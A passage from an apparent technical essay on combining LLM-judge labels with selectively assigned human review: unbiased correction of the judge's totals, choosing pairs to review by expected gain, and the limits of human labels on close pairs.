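2. A small model predicts the judge's error from its stated confidence, and learns from the human labels as they arrive.
3. Each pair gets a chance of human review, π, in proportion to the square root of its predicted error.
4. The reviewed pairs correct the judge's total.

Write J = 1 if the judge chose A and 0 otherwise, H for the human choice on the same scale, and R = 1 if a person reviewed the pair. The estimated share is the average over all pairs of:

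J + (H − J) × R / π

Suppose the judge chose A (labelled 1), a person would choose B (labelled 0), and the pair has a 10% chance of human review. If the pair is reviewed, the correction is (0 − 1) / 0.1 = −10. Dividing by 0.1 makes the pair also count for nine similar pairs that nobody reviewed. The average correction is 0.1 × (−10) = −1, so the corrected label averages 1 − 1 = 0, which matches the person's choice.

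The calculation uses the chance of review, which the developer sets, and doesn't assume the judge's confidence is accurate. With enough data, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased or its confidence is meaningless. But every pair must have some chance of review, because if people never check verdicts with 99% confidence, the calculation can't correct for errors among them.

Inaccurate confidence makes the estimate less precise. For example, a judge might state 99% confidence on half of 10,000 pairs and 60% on the rest. With a budget of 500 human labels, review chances based on those figures would be 1.4% and 8.6%. If the stated confidence is accurate, the 95% margin of error is 3.1 percentage points, compared with 3.9 if every pair has the same chance of review. If the judge is actually wrong on 20.5% of the pairs in each half, the margin grows to 5.7 points, because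 each error found in the 99% half counts about 73 times. Using 500 human labels without the judge would give a margin of 4.3 points if wins were evenly split.

Gligorić and colleagues use two safeguards against this. Their error model can learn from the first batches of human labels that the confidence is uninformative. They also multiply the judge's labels in the formula by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the error, so that a bad judge has little effect on the result. This factor can't correct for a bad choice of which items to review. In their abstract, they guarantee a result no less accurate than one from human labels alone, but in the discussion they concede that poor confidence can make it worse.

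In the experiments, GPT-4o labelled texts for politeness, political leaning and attitudes to global warming. With 500 human labels, the method's estimates were as precise as estimates from 30% to 319% more human labels, depending on the quantity being estimated. Its 90% confidence intervals contained the reference value in 91% to 97% of trials, compared with 0% to 90% for intervals from GPT-4o's labels alone. The 0% was for global warming, where GPT-4o agreed with people most often but the estimate from its labels was in the wrong direction.

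Adding random noise to the stated confidence on the global warming task only reduced the gain from 43% to 41% at the highest noise level, although the gain in the main results is 103% for the same task and budget. Gligorić and colleagues attribute this robustness to the factor applied to the judge's labels, so the result isn't strong evidence that self-reported confidence was a good way to choose items.

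The method corrects only the total. A developer who wants training labels still has the judge's uncorrected verdict on every pair that nobody reviewed.

### Likely wrong and worth correcting

When the aim is to improve individual choices, the pairs most likely to be wrong aren't always the ones to review first. The expected gain from a review has two factors:

expected gain = chance that the choice is wrong × loss if it is wrong

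Suppose a judge has a 45% chance of choosing the wrong poem, but the poems differ by only 0.02 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. The expected gain from human review is 0.45 × 0.02 = 0.009. If the judge has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong train time and that error would lose 0.60, the expected gain is 0.06, so the train question should be reviewed first. If a developer is counting wrong labels, every error counts equally, so the poems should be reviewed first because the judge is more likely to be wrong about them.

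Landesberg used 500 prompts to test several ways of choosing what to review. The judge scored four responses to each prompt separately, and the response with the highest score was chosen. Review replaced that choice with the response that had the best reference score. Because the judge scored each response on its own, the results may not hold for direct comparisons between responses.

The width of the judge's self-reported 95% intervals correlated with the gain from review at 0.26, as did the spread of five repeated scores. The top response's lead over the second correlated at only 0.01, mainly because the top scores were nearly always tied. With enough budget to review a quarter of the prompts, random selection gave an average quality of 0.798, selection by interval width gave 0.808, and perfect selection would have given 0.836. Interval width therefore captured 26% of the achievable gain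 over random selection. Only 74% of the intervals contained the reference value, but they were still useful for selection, which depends only on their relative widths.

Interval width was useful mainly because it predicted how large the loss would be when the choice was wrong. Its correlation with the size of the loss among wrong choices was 0.34, compared with only 0.08 for whether the choice was wrong. When Landesberg sorted the prompts into five groups by the spread of repeated scores, the groups with more spread tended to have slightly fewer errors but a larger loss per error. A signal can therefore be good for assigning review despite a poor AUROC, and reviewers guided by a signal with a good AUROC may mostly see pairs where the choice hardly matters.

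Review is also useful only if the reviewer can judge which response is better. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends some of a reward model's comparisons to a stronger judge. It selects them by the uncertainty that comes from unfamiliar pairs and leaves out uncertainty that comes from divided human preferences, because a stronger judge may add little where people disagree. This improved accuracy more than sending the same number of pairs at random. The uncertainty measure needs the reward model's internal activations, and a developer who sees only text has no direct equivalent.

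Human labels on difficult pairs can be wrong too. *RLTHF* (2025), which directs human effort to pairs that are hard for a model, found that some of those pairs already had incorrect human labels, and that these errors could spread through later rounds of training. The researchers reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR where their model disagreed with them, and models trained on the altered labels improved more. A single human label on a close pair is therefore weak evidence against the judge, so it may be better to review fewer pairs and have several people label each one.
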